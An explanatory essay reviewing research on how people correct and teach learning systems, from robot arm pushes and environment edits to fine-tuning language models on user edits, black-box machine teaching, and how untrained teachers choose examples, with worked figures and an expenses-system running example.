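People often correct a robot by moving its arm by hand. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a robot carrying coffee over a laptop near a table. When the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, it also moves away from the table. Suppose the robot spent 30% of its path above the laptop and 50% above the table, and the push reduces these to 10% and 30%. Both shares fall by 20 percentage points, so the preference perceptron lowers the weights for the laptop and the table equally. The robot now avoids the table too, although the owner may want it to pass over it.

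Losey and O'Malley replace the perceptron's fixed step with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter tracks the uncertainty of each weight, which may be low for the laptop and high for the table. If no more corrections are coming, the robot can avoid the table to be safe. If the owner is still available, the robot can choose a starting position, or the layout of a simulated room, in which the next correction will reduce the uncertainty most. It can make this choice in advance because the filter's estimate of the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on what the owner does.

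The person can also remove the ambiguity by changing the surroundings. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* by Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Only the objects' positions have changed, so only they can explain the difference. This form of correction can also express preferences that no push can, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when both are on the table.

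Ngui and colleagues tested the idea with a laptop and a cup side by side, where only the laptop mattered. All of their models learned to avoid the area around both objects when trained on corrections to the robot's path. When the training examples moved the laptop instead, one model, which used hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the robot's hand, learned something close to the right preference. Two models that had to learn such relationships avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether other people would find this form of correction natural.

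An overseer could correct an expenses system in a similar way, by saying how the claim would have to differ for the system's decision to be right. "This refusal would have been right if there had been no receipt" identifies the receipt as the feature that matters, which "pay this claim" does not.

The timing of a correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects. Each correction provides two kinds of comparison: the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned, and the robot's behaviour was presumably getting worse just before the person intervened.

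Comparing the corrected path with the planned one worked best for inferring the person's goal, while the moments before the correction worked best for predicting when a person would step in. When a learner was trained on those earlier moments, its predictions were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for one trained on the corrected path.

The learner inferred the goal much more accurately when it compared the two paths point by point than when it compared them as wholes. Its error was 0.07 instead of 0.70 on KL divergence, a standard measure where lower is better. The corrections were the same in both cases, so the improvement took no extra time from the person. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't test whether a robot that learns this way needs fewer corrections afterwards.

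### "No, gently"

A few words can also narrow down what a correction means. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, imagine a robot that has to wipe marker ink firmly but almonds gently. Their simulation uses coloured shapes instead. A full correction gives the rule, as in "no, when you see red squares do it gently", while a partial one is just "no, gently".

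The learner can conclude from those two words that the action was wrong, that it wasn't gentle, and that something about the situation calls for gentleness. If the learner sees a red square, the reason could be that it is red, that it is square, or both. The learner gives some weight to all three explanations and uses later cases to decide between them.

The learner faced 100 situations in each trial, and the table shows the average number of mistakes over five trials.

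| Learner | Half of the rules given only in part | All rules given in full |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 31 | 16 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 16 | 10 |
| Uses the words, but ignores "yes" | 13 | 7 |
| Uses the words and "yes" | 11 | 5 |

The two columns use different rules, and those in the first were harder even for a learner acting at random. The best learner made 35% as many mistakes as the random one with partial corrections, and 31% as many with full corrections. Leaving out the reason therefore seems to have hurt learning only slightly here, where each correction had only a few possible explanations. A correction to an expense claim, which has ten features, would have many more possible explanations.

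The learner also did better when it used the teacher's "yes". From the corrections, it mostly learned which actions weren't gentle, while the confirmations gave it examples of actions that were. An overseer who records only the errors loses those examples.

### Edited text

People who use writing assistants and coding agents correct them all the time by editing what they produce. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that developers can use each edit in three ways:

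- As supervision, the edited text is the right answer, and the model learns to produce it.
- As a preference, the edited text is better than the original, and methods such as DPO can learn from the pair.
- As a cost, the amount of editing measures how bad the original was, and the model learns to produce text that needs less of it.

Supervision works well if users keep editing until they reach the best answer. If they stop early, the model learns to copy unfinished work. Misra and colleagues prove that this method can leave an error of order (1 − γ) · *D*, however many edits the developers collect. *D* is the distance between the original model's answers and the ideal ones, and γ is the lowest chance that a user's edit produces the best answer. The remaining error is of order 0.1*D* when γ is 0.9 and 0.8*D* when γ is 0.2.

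Learning from preferences avoids this problem because the edited text only has to be better than the original. It needs more data when the recorded pairs reveal little about the kinds of answer the trained model will give. Learning from edit size works best when edit size follows a simple pattern and the original model already produces good answers fairly often. Edit size also reflects the amount of typing more than the importance of the change, since adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

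Misra and colleagues tested supervision and preferences on summaries and emails. A language model with hidden style preferences played the user. It edited for all of these preferences in some of the training data and for only a few at a time in the rest. The table shows how much a user who cared about every preference then had to edit the trained models' texts, as a proportion of the text's length.

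| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Partial edits removed almost all the benefit of supervised training for summaries, as the theory predicts. Preference training handled partial edits better, but with full edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. Combining the two in one training objective gave the best summaries by a wide margin, though not the best emails. The method in the last row, which was never far behind the best, trains a model in each of these ways, then tries the models on the user and increasingly picks the one whose texts need the least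 editing.

The ranking might be different with real users. It is safest for developers to store the request, the original text and the edited text, so they can use the edits in any of these ways. Keeping only the final version would limit them to supervision, the method that degrades most when edits are incomplete.

### Small edits that make the answer right

The opposite mistake is to change too much. A reviewer may find it easier to replace a faulty answer with a reference solution than to fix it, but the learner may find that solution harder to learn from. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on the smallest edit that makes its own failed answer correct. A stronger model makes the edits, so the results are about what a learner can use, not what a person can easily write.

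Researchers compared corrections of different sizes using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and school mathematics problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts. Every correction was right.

| Correction | Success on the hard problems, relative to the smallest edit | Accuracy on other problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | 1.00 | 92% |
| Larger rewrite | 0.54 | between the rows above and below |
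| Largest rewrite | 0.45 | 81% |
| Reference solution | 0.87 | 74% |

The untrained model scored about 96% on the other problems. Every form of correction lowered that score, and the reference solutions lowered it the most. But they also improved the model's score on the hard problems more than either rewrite did, so distance from the model's own answer can't fully explain the results.

The paper's theory links the damage to length. Its bound on the learner's shortfall includes a term proportional to *m* · *H*, where *m* is the size of the edit and *H* is the length of the answer in tokens (the short pieces of text a language model handles). More training doesn't reduce this term. For a 1,000-token answer, the term is 100 times larger for a complete rewrite than for a 10-token edit.

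This advice is compatible with coactive learning, where larger improvements speed up learning, because α measures how much an edit improves the answer and *m* measures how much of the text it changes. Fixing one wrong step in a calculation can close the whole gap by changing only a few tokens.

Corrections also go out of date. When Deshmukh and colleagues collected them once and reused them throughout training, success on the hard problems levelled off at about 20%, and the model kept only 60% of its original accuracy on other problems. When they corrected the model's latest attempts in each round, success reached 37% with no loss of accuracy. A team that can collect 500 corrections should therefore spread them over several versions of a system rather than use them all on the first.

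The learner did best when its training focused on the words the edit had changed and also included answers it had got right by itself. Without those right answers, it did only 73% as well on the hard problems. Confirmed answers are worth keeping, as was the teacher's "yes" in the wiping task.

A small edit isn't always possible, because a solution that takes the wrong approach from the first line may need a complete rewrite. In one test, the model making the corrections could initially repair only 9% of the failed attempts.

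### A rule for choosing the form

A more informative correction usually takes longer to write. Whether it is worth the time depends on how long it takes to find another error. If each output takes *t* minutes to read and a share *p* of outputs need correcting, the overseer finds an error every *t*/*p* minutes on average. The fuller correction is the better choice if it has the higher value of

what the learner gains/(*t*/*p* + minutes to write the correction).

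Suppose reading an output takes two minutes, rejecting it takes almost no time and writing out the right answer takes five. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the overseer spends 100 minutes on average finding each error. Writing the full correction raises the total to 105 minutes, so it has to teach only 5% more than a rejection to be worthwhile. It nearly always will, since one right answer can replace about 50 rejections when there are 100 possible answers. If half the outputs are wrong, finding an error takes only four minutes on average, and the full correction has to teach 2.25 times as much as a rejection. Short corrections therefore make most sense early on, when errors are common, and corrections should become fuller as the system improves.

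The best form also depends on what the overseer knows:

| What the overseer knows | What to give | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | A rejection | Which other answer is right |
| Which way it should change | A direction, such as "shorter" | How far to go |
| How to make it better | An edit, for use as a preference | How much better it could be |
| What would be right | The smallest edit that makes it right | Which other cases the edit applies to |
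| Why it is wrong | The edit and the reason, or a changed case in which the output would be right | How the reason combines with others |

The overseer should go as far down the table as their knowledge allows, provided the extra time passes the test above. They shouldn't go further by guessing. An overseer who knows only that a payment limit is too low should say "higher", because a wrong figure could permanently rule out the right one.

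## Checking how the learner generalizes from a correction

A correction gives the right answer in one case, and the learner has to infer what to do in other cases. Two learners can infer different rules from the same correction, so an overseer needs to find out how a particular learner generalizes.

### When the teacher doesn't know the learner

A teaching set that is the smallest possible for one learner can fail with another. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, give an example in which every case has several numerical features, either all positive or all negative. The right answer is "yes" when they are positive. Each possible learner looks at only one feature and places a cut-off on it. With three features, there are six cases:

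| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| −A | −1 | −2 | −3 | no |
| −B | −2 | −1 | −3 | no |
| −C | −2 | −3 | −1 | no |

A learner that uses feature 1 needs only A and −A, which lie closest to zero on that feature. A learner that uses feature 2 could see the same pair, place its cut-off at 1.5, and then get B wrong. A teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to show all six cases. With 1,000 features, two examples are enough if the teacher knows which feature the learner uses, but otherwise the teacher has to show all 2,000.

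The teacher can avoid this by testing the learner between examples. The method that Dasgupta and colleagues propose needs no knowledge of how the learner works, except that its hypothesis always fits the examples so far and that the right one is available to it:

1. Give each of the *m* cases a weight of 1/*m* and a random threshold.
2. Test the learner on every case, and stop if it makes no errors.
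3. Double the weights of the cases it got wrong until they add up to at least 1. Show the learner the right answer for any case whose weight passes its threshold.
4. Go back to step 2.

Cases that the learner keeps getting wrong gain weight fastest, so they are the likeliest to become examples. If *t* is the size of the smallest teaching set for this learner, *N* is the number of hypotheses and δ is the allowed chance of failure, the expected number of examples is at most

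(1 + *t* · log₂(2*m*)) · ln(*N*/δ).

In the version with 1,000 features, each learner has at most seven hypotheses that differ on the 2,000 cases. With δ = 5%, the limit is about 123 examples.

The method saves examples but requires many tests. The teacher tests the learner on all 2,000 cases in each round, and there can be about 24 rounds. A machine can easily answer that many questions, but the teacher must already know the right answers. The method therefore suits an overseer who has a set of checked cases, such as last year's audited expense claims. Some of this testing is unavoidable if the teacher knows nothing about the learner, because the learner could be wrong on any case that the teacher has neither tested nor shown.

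A learner that can report its own uncertainty saves the teacher work, because the teacher can go through the cases in random order and supply an answer only when the hypotheses in the learner's version space disagree. Like query by committee, this method can miss errors that all the hypotheses share.

Testing the learner saves more examples on some tasks than on others. A support vector machine came within one percentage point of its full accuracy after 19 examples on a set of 4,000 points in moon-shaped clusters, but it needed 4,445 examples on a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach when the teacher and learner describe cases by different features. The teacher gives the learner "exams" to estimate what it has learned so far.

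### Learners that misread an example

The earlier estimates assume that a learner can always tell whether a rule fits an example, but people and language models sometimes make mistakes. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners that misjudge this with a probability that depends on both the rule and the example. For instance, a learner is more likely to misjudge whether 8250715087503 is prime than whether it is even.

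A learner that permanently discards any rule that seems not to fit an example can lose the right one, even if all the teacher's labels are correct. Suppose each example has a 10% chance of making the learner wrongly reject the right rule. The learner still has that rule 59% of the time after five examples but only 35% of the time after ten, so extra teaching does harm.

Telle and colleagues suggest that the learner keep every rule, count how many examples each one seems to fit, and choose the rule with the highest count. Suppose the learner has two rules, which disagree on two examples. For each rule, the learner misjudges whether it fits the easy example 10% of the time and the hard one 20%. The table shows the learner's chance of ending up with only the right rule, or with the right rule ahead.

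| Examples shown | Learner that discards rules | Learner that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard one only | 64% | 64% |
| Easy one only | 81% | 81% |
| Both | 71% | 89% |

More examples never hurt the counting learner, as long as each example's error rate is below one half and the same for every rule.

Since such a learner might always pick the wrong rule, Telle and colleagues define success as probably approximately correct (PAC) teaching. The teacher looks for a small set of examples *S* such that

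P[sim(*L*(*S*), *c*\*) ≥ *q*] ≥ *p*.

Here *L*(*S*) is the rule the learner picks, *c*\* is the right rule, and sim is the share of cases on which the two agree. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.99, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of picking a rule that agrees with the right one on at least 99% of cases. The randomness comes from the learner's own mistakes, rather than from drawing examples at random as in ordinary PAC learning. A second version of the definition, for a learner that will also apply the rule itself, includes the mistakes it will make when applying it.

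Their experiment used GPT-5-nano, a small language model, set to minimal reasoning. The examples were the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the five possible rules were that a number is a multiple of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. To find out which examples were hard to check, the researchers asked the model 20 times whether each number was divisible by each of the five divisors. They then took the numbers divisible by only one of the five and asked the model 100 times which one it was. The teaching error is the share of wrong answers.

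When the teacher used numbers that the model could check reliably, the teaching error was often zero and always below 10%. A teacher who chose numbers without considering this risked an error that was often above 50% and sometimes 100%. Some numbers, especially multiples of 5, worked well even though the model often misjudged them. Telle and colleagues suggest that the model could confirm 5 as a divisor without trying the others.

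The results were much worse when the model had to combine two examples. For instance, 35 is a multiple of both 5 and 7, so a teacher who wants to teach "multiple of 5" can rule out "multiple of 7" by adding that 119, which is a multiple of 7, does not fit the rule. The table shows the examples chosen by a method that favours those that fit the fewest rules by the model's estimate.

| Right answer | Single example | Teaching error | Pair (a multiple, not a multiple) | Teaching error |
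|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 35, 119 | 77% |
| 7 | 14 | 0% | 35, 660 | 64% |
| 11 | 11 | 2% | 55, 190 | 39% |
| 13 | 13 | 0% | 429, 374 | 78% |
| 17 | 34 | 0% | 357, 672 | 100% |

For pairs of examples, teaching errors still tended to rise with checking errors, but more weakly. An easily checked example is therefore a good choice when it is enough on its own, but it helps less when the learner has to reason from several. The researchers picked a weak model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes on these checks, so the figures apply only to tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Measuring the checking errors took 100,000 questions, but an overseer can get some of the benefit without measuring them by choosing clear cases, such as a claim with no receipt rather than one with a receipt for part of the amount.

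### Corrections the learner can't represent

Sometimes no hypothesis in the class fits what the person wants, as with the expenses system that couldn't learn "a receipt or a manager's note". *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that updates anyway. The arm is carrying a cup, and the only preference it can learn is how close to stay to the table. When a person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright, the push also changes the arm's height slightly. The robot treats this change as a preference about height, and its motion starts to oscillate.

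The robot can detect the problem by working out how efficient the push was. It calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. Its confidence that it understands the correction is

β = *k*/(2λ(‖**u**‖² − ‖**u**\*‖²)),

where **u** is the actual push, **u**\* is the smallest one, *k* is the number of dimensions in a push and λ is how much people are assumed to mind the effort. Suppose a push of size 2 would have been enough to lower the arm as far as it moved. If the person used a push of size 2.5, lowering the arm was probably the aim. If they used a push of size 10, they were probably trying to do something else, and the confidence is about 43 times lower. The robot then makes a smaller update, or none.

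Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who corrected either the cup's height or its angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its motion was significantly closer to the desired one if it estimated its confidence than if it trusted every correction. When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also didn't report a significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. Ignoring a correction prevents damage, but the robot can't learn to hold the cup upright until someone adds the missing feature.

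This check can miss a problem when two features are correlated. In another test, people guided the robot's arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, so it became confident that they cared about avoiding the laptop. The mistake became clear from paths that didn't avoid the laptop.

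Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer hypothesis classes, where almost any single correction fits some hypothesis. It may take many varied corrections to show that no hypothesis fits them all. Language models are an extreme case, so an overseer can't rely on one to signal that it has misunderstood.

### Learners that assume a helpful teacher

A learner can get more from an example by inferring why the teacher chose it, as in recursive teaching. This is risky if the teacher didn't choose it with the learner in mind.

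*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. A "literal" person just walks to their destination, and if grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A "pedagogic" person who knows that grass is allowed always takes the grass, to show the robot that it is. If the robot starts out undecided and sees someone take the pavement, it will put the chance that grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes the person is literal, but will be certain if it assumes the person is teaching. If the person was actually literal, the certain robot will be wrong one time in three.

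Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is at least as bad as wrongly assuming there isn't one, in any task where the person and robot share the same goal. The four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot assumes literal behaviour.
3. The person is literal, and the robot assumes literal behaviour.
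4. The person is literal, and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof compares each combination with the next. Combination 1 is at least as good as 2 because its robot responds in the best way to a person who teaches. Combination 2 is at least as good as 3 because teaching by definition does not make a literal robot do worse. Combination 3 is at least as good as 4 because its robot responds in the best way to a literal person.

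With real people, the robot that assumed teaching did even worse than the proof suggests. Milli and Dragan used paths that 60 people had drawn through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of them while trying to teach. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. One reason is that the literal model fitted 30% of those people better. In simulations, this lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot's. People must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways too. A mixture of the two models predicted people's paths much better, but the robot was no more accurate when it used the mixture to work out what people meant.

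In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that a learner did clearly better when it assumed its teacher was choosing helpful examples. Their learner compares the chosen example with the ones the teacher passed over, and shifts its weights further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen one. They asked 20 students to teach it which squares on a small map were good or bad. At each step, a student saw the learner's current estimate of each square and picked the most helpful of ten arrows. The learner ended up significantly closer to the truth than one that learned from each chosen arrow without comparing it with the others. But when a program picked the arrows at random, the advantage disappeared and the results varied much more.

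The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Yuan and colleagues gave people a short menu, showed them the learner's current beliefs and asked them to make the most helpful choice. In the data that Milli and Dragan used, people drew whole paths, and their own score depended on the route. A reviewer's corrections can resemble either situation. When a reviewer reads ten outputs and corrects the most instructive error, the learner can also infer something from the other nine, but it can infer little from them if the reviewer fixes whatever turns up. Taking corrections literally is safer unless the learner knows which outputs the reviewer read and the reviewer has agreed to choose helpfully.

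### A better next step without a better result

A correction can work immediately and still not change the outcome of the task. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a compressed version of the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as it played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They went back to five points where the model had made a serious error and sampled new replies. Some requests were unchanged, some included advice to check, and some included a note stating the fact the model had missed.

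On average across the five points, the model's next step matched that of a successful play 33% of the time with no help, 23% with advice to check and 68% with the note. The model could use the fact when given it, but advice to check didn't lead it to find the fact.

The researchers then built a broader package that combined such notes with test actions, error reports for failing code and a reset that the model could request. The mean score was 19.19 over 975 plays with the package and 18.84 over 975 plays without it. The difference of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be chance, and most of it came from two games that the researchers had used during development. A small benefit is still possible, but a gain of more than about 1.7 points is unlikely.

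Checking whether a correction worked is hard partly because a system often recovers without help. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays at a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each. With no fix, 19 of the 40 attempts completed the level, so a useless fix tried once would have seemed to work about half the time. They also tested a cue that pointed out a colour the model hadn't been shown. In the game where they had noticed this gap, the cue raised completions starting from one point from 9 out of 20 attempts to 17 out of 20. Starting from points in three other games, the model completed the level in 14 out of 30 attempts both with and without the cue.

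The model could also learn the wrong lesson from corrections. After training on 736 rewritten replies that included checks of its rules and expectations, it checked 82% of the rules it wrote down, up from 18%, but completed only 55 levels in the same time, down from 141. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no examples of when a check wasn't worth the time.

### Testing a single correction

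An overseer can find out what a system has learned from a correction by testing the system on three kinds of case. Suppose the expenses system refuses a taxi fare that has a manager's note but no receipt, and the overseer corrects that decision.

- **Near cases** differ only in details, such as another taxi fare with a note.
- **Far cases** look different but follow the same rule, such as a hotel bill with a note.
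- **Unrelated cases** should keep the same answer, such as a duplicate claim or a taxi fare with neither a receipt nor a note.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a few cases of each kind from claims that people have already checked.
2. Run the system on each case ten times and record its answers.
3. Make the one correction, then run the same cases ten times again.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

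Running the cases before the correction shows how often the system already gets them right. If it gets a case right half the time, one success after the correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, but nine or more successes in ten runs would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

| Near cases | Far cases | Unrelated cases | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
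| No better | No better | Unchanged | The system misread the correction or can't represent it | Try a plainer example, then look for a missing feature |
| Better | No better | Unchanged | It learned something too narrow | Correct a far case or give the reason |
| Better | Better | Worse | It learned something too broad | Add a case where the old answer was right |
| Better | Better | Unchanged | It probably learned the intended rule | Move on to another error |

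If the overseer uses a test case in a later correction, they should replace it with a new one, because the system may have learned that case without learning the rule.

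## How untrained people choose examples

Most people who correct AI systems have never learned which corrections teach the most. Researchers have given such people a simple teaching task and compared their examples with the best possible ones. People's choices often differ from the best examples, but some of the differences make sense for a teacher who doesn't know how the learner uses examples.

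### Teaching a robot what to pick up

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from the least graspable (a building) to the most graspable (a toothbrush). They then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each photograph, which set their own cut-off along the ruler.

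The participants then left the room briefly, supposedly so that the robot could study the order of the cards. When they came back, they held up one card at a time and told the robot whether the object was graspable. The researchers asked them to use as few cards as they felt necessary. The participants didn't know that the robot only turned its gaze towards movement and learned nothing.

In theory, two cards are enough, one on each side of the participant's cut-off, but nobody started at the cut-off. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. They used about eight cards on average, and the longest lesson took 15. Most of them said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

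Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies:

| Strategy | What the teacher did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extremes first | Began with a clear case of each label, then moved in towards the cut-off | 14 |
| Linear | Worked along the ruler from one end towards the other | 14 |
| Positive only | Showed only graspable objects | 3 |

The sorting was rough. Apart from the positive-only lessons, the researchers sorted by whether the first two cards had different labels, and they reassigned two people by hand.

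All three people who showed only graspable objects were among the 16 who could speak freely to the robot, and they explained why the objects were graspable. The other 15 people could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". The paper reports this difference as significant, but chance alone would put all three in the larger group about one time in eight.

### Why clear cases can be a good start

Khan and colleagues suggest that people start with clear cases because the learner may be looking at the wrong feature. A robot that sees a spoon and a squirrel might conclude that graspable things are shiny, or that they don't have tails.

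In the model, every object has a value between 0 and 1 on each of several features. Only one feature matters, and its cut-off is 0.5. Each of the learner's hypotheses uses a single feature and a cut-off. The learner picks a hypothesis at random from those that still fit the examples, keeps it until an example contradicts it, then picks again.

The teacher shows one positive and one negative example, equally far from 0.5 on the relevant feature. Let *g* be the gap between them on that feature. The teacher ignores the other features, so the two examples differ at random on each, by 1/3 on average. Let *c* be the sum of those irrelevant gaps.

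The cut-offs that still fit are the ones that lie inside a gap. If the learner picks one on an irrelevant feature, it is wrong half the time. If it picks one on the relevant feature, it is wrong *g*/4 of the time on average. Its expected error is therefore

(*g*²/4 + *c*/2)/(*g* + *c*),

which is smallest when *g* = √(*c*² + 2*c*) − *c*.

Two examples close to the cut-off would locate it precisely for a learner that used the right feature. But very few hypotheses that use that feature fit both examples, so the learner will almost certainly pick a hypothesis that uses a wrong feature. Clear cases make the learner more likely to pick the right feature, but they locate the cut-off less accurately. The table uses the average value of *c*.

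| Irrelevant features | Best values for the first two examples | Expected error | Expected error with two examples at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As close to 0.5 as possible | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.06 and 0.94 | 44% | 50% |
| 99 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 49% | 50% |

With more irrelevant features, the best examples are further apart, but using them helps less. With 99 irrelevant features, the learner is still close to guessing after two examples, wherever the teacher starts.

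Later examples help by ruling out irrelevant features. An irrelevant feature remains a candidate only if it happens to separate all the positive examples from all the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the chance of this is 1 in 3 after four examples, 1 in 10 after six and 1 in 35 after eight. As more irrelevant features are ruled out, the teacher should choose examples closer to the cut-off. With nine irrelevant features, the best values for the seventh and eighth examples are 0.39 and 0.61, and the expected error is then about 11%. People used eight cards on average, which is not excessive by this standard.

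The result depends heavily on how the learner chooses. Because it picks from all the remaining cut-offs at once, it favours features with wide gaps. If it gave each feature an equal chance and then chose a cut-off, clear cases wouldn't make the right feature any more likely. Two examples at the cut-off would then be the best start, however many irrelevant features there were. The model also assumes that the teacher wants the lowest error after every step, but errors during the lesson matter less if the learner won't be used until the lesson is over.

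The last assumption is that the teacher ignores the irrelevant features. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, points out that a teacher who kept these features the same across examples would need only two. In the expenses example, each refused claim was matched with a payable one in this way, but such matching is hardly possible with photographs of animals and furniture.

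### When the examples differ in only one way

Khan and colleagues predicted that people would start at the boundary if the items had no irrelevant features. Zhu reports a later version of the task that replaced everyday objects with plain lines to be sorted into "pass" and "fail". This time, 56% of the teachers started at the boundary.

That supports the explanation, particularly as the prediction came first. But familiarity may also account for some of the change, because people already know what a very graspable object looks like but have no typical example in mind of a line that passes. The other 44% still started away from the boundary, even though they no longer had a reason to under the argument about irrelevant features.

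People also chose boundary cases in the rectangle game, which *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) used to study teaching. Eighteen students saw a series of rectangles. For each one, they marked points to help someone else work out where it was, and a computer program showed whether each point was inside or outside. When they marked two points, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners and 97% of the points outside were close to its edge, after adjustment for area. The points had no features except their position, so nothing else about them could mislead the learner.

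### A model of helpful teaching

Shafto and colleagues call this way of choosing examples pedagogical sampling. The teacher is more likely to show examples *d* if they would lead the learner to believe the right hypothesis *h*:

P(teacher shows *d*, given *h*) ∝ P(learner believes *h*, given *d*)^α.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. If one example would make the learner 80% sure of the right rule and another would make it 40% sure, a teacher with an α of 1 shows the first twice as often as the second, and a teacher with an α of 3 shows it eight times as often. As α grows, the teacher comes to show only the better example. With an α of 0, the teacher picks any correct example at random.

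A teacher may be wrong about which example is best for a learner. Shafto and colleagues argue that a less strict preference for the best example is safer when the teacher isn't sure what the learner already believes. They set α to 1 in all their comparisons with people.

The learner, in turn, favours hypotheses for which a helpful teacher would probably have chosen these examples. Each side's reasoning depends on the other's, so the model solves for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other. In the rectangle game, a learner that expects points in opposite corners will draw the smallest rectangle that contains both, so opposite corners are the best points to show. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points did draw rectangles with those points near the corners, while students who picked the points themselves didn't.

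The same model predicts that people will choose different examples when there is no sharp boundary to teach. In another experiment, 28 students saw 27 cards, each with a line on it, and chose three to show someone else how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicted. Drawing three cards at random would give that combination about 18% of the time.

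*What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The best predictor of people's choices was how well a set of examples represented the category as a whole, either alone or combined with how varied the examples were. Strategies based only on how typical the examples were, or only on how varied they were, predicted the choices less well.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

People who make up their own examples can match the irrelevant features. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people online to teach a friend four text patterns: three or more copies of the letter *a*, exactly five digits, anything ending in *s*, and anything in square brackets. Participants wrote as many examples as they liked and said whether each one fitted the pattern. Most had no programming experience.

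When untrained people gave examples that didn't fit a pattern, they often chose near misses, such as text with an opening bracket but no closing one. Many of these were also small changes to an example that did fit. To teach the five-digit pattern, a person might write 12345 as an example that fits, then 1234 as one that doesn't.

To measure this, Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were at most two edits apart. The examples formed an average of 3.27 groups per lesson, compared with about five if people had chosen each one independently. Most groups started with an example that fitted the pattern (102, against 28 that didn't). These teachers therefore also usually began with a positive example, but their next examples were close to the pattern's boundary.

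They may have done so because they could write whatever they needed, while the participants with photographs had to use the cards they had. Ouyang and Frank suggest that people may teach differently when they can only select or modify examples, as when a doctor points out tumours on X-rays. Overseers are usually in that position because they have to work with the system's outputs. But they can create a matched pair by making a small edit to a faulty output, with the original as the near miss.

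A learner can make use of these habits. Ouyang and Frank compared two learning programs that had to choose between the right pattern and two similar ones. The first treated the examples as if nobody had selected them, and the second assumed a helpful teacher had. In one of the most favourable settings, the second program gave the right pattern a probability of 0.8, and the first gave it 0.25. In the least favourable settings, the two did about equally well. The second program's model of a helpful teacher was based on examples that people had written for the same patterns. That may be why it avoided the problem that Milli and Dragan's robot had when it assumed people were teaching.

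The teachers also mislabelled 6.6% of their examples. If errors were independent, a lesson of eight examples would contain at least one wrong label 42% of the time, and a single wrong label makes a version-space learner discard the right rule.

### What teachers assume about the learner

When Ouyang and Frank showed the lessons to other people, some thought the digits in the five-digit pattern had to be in increasing order. The example 12345 allows that reading, and a teacher who already knows the rule can easily overlook it. A number such as 58432 would have ruled it out.

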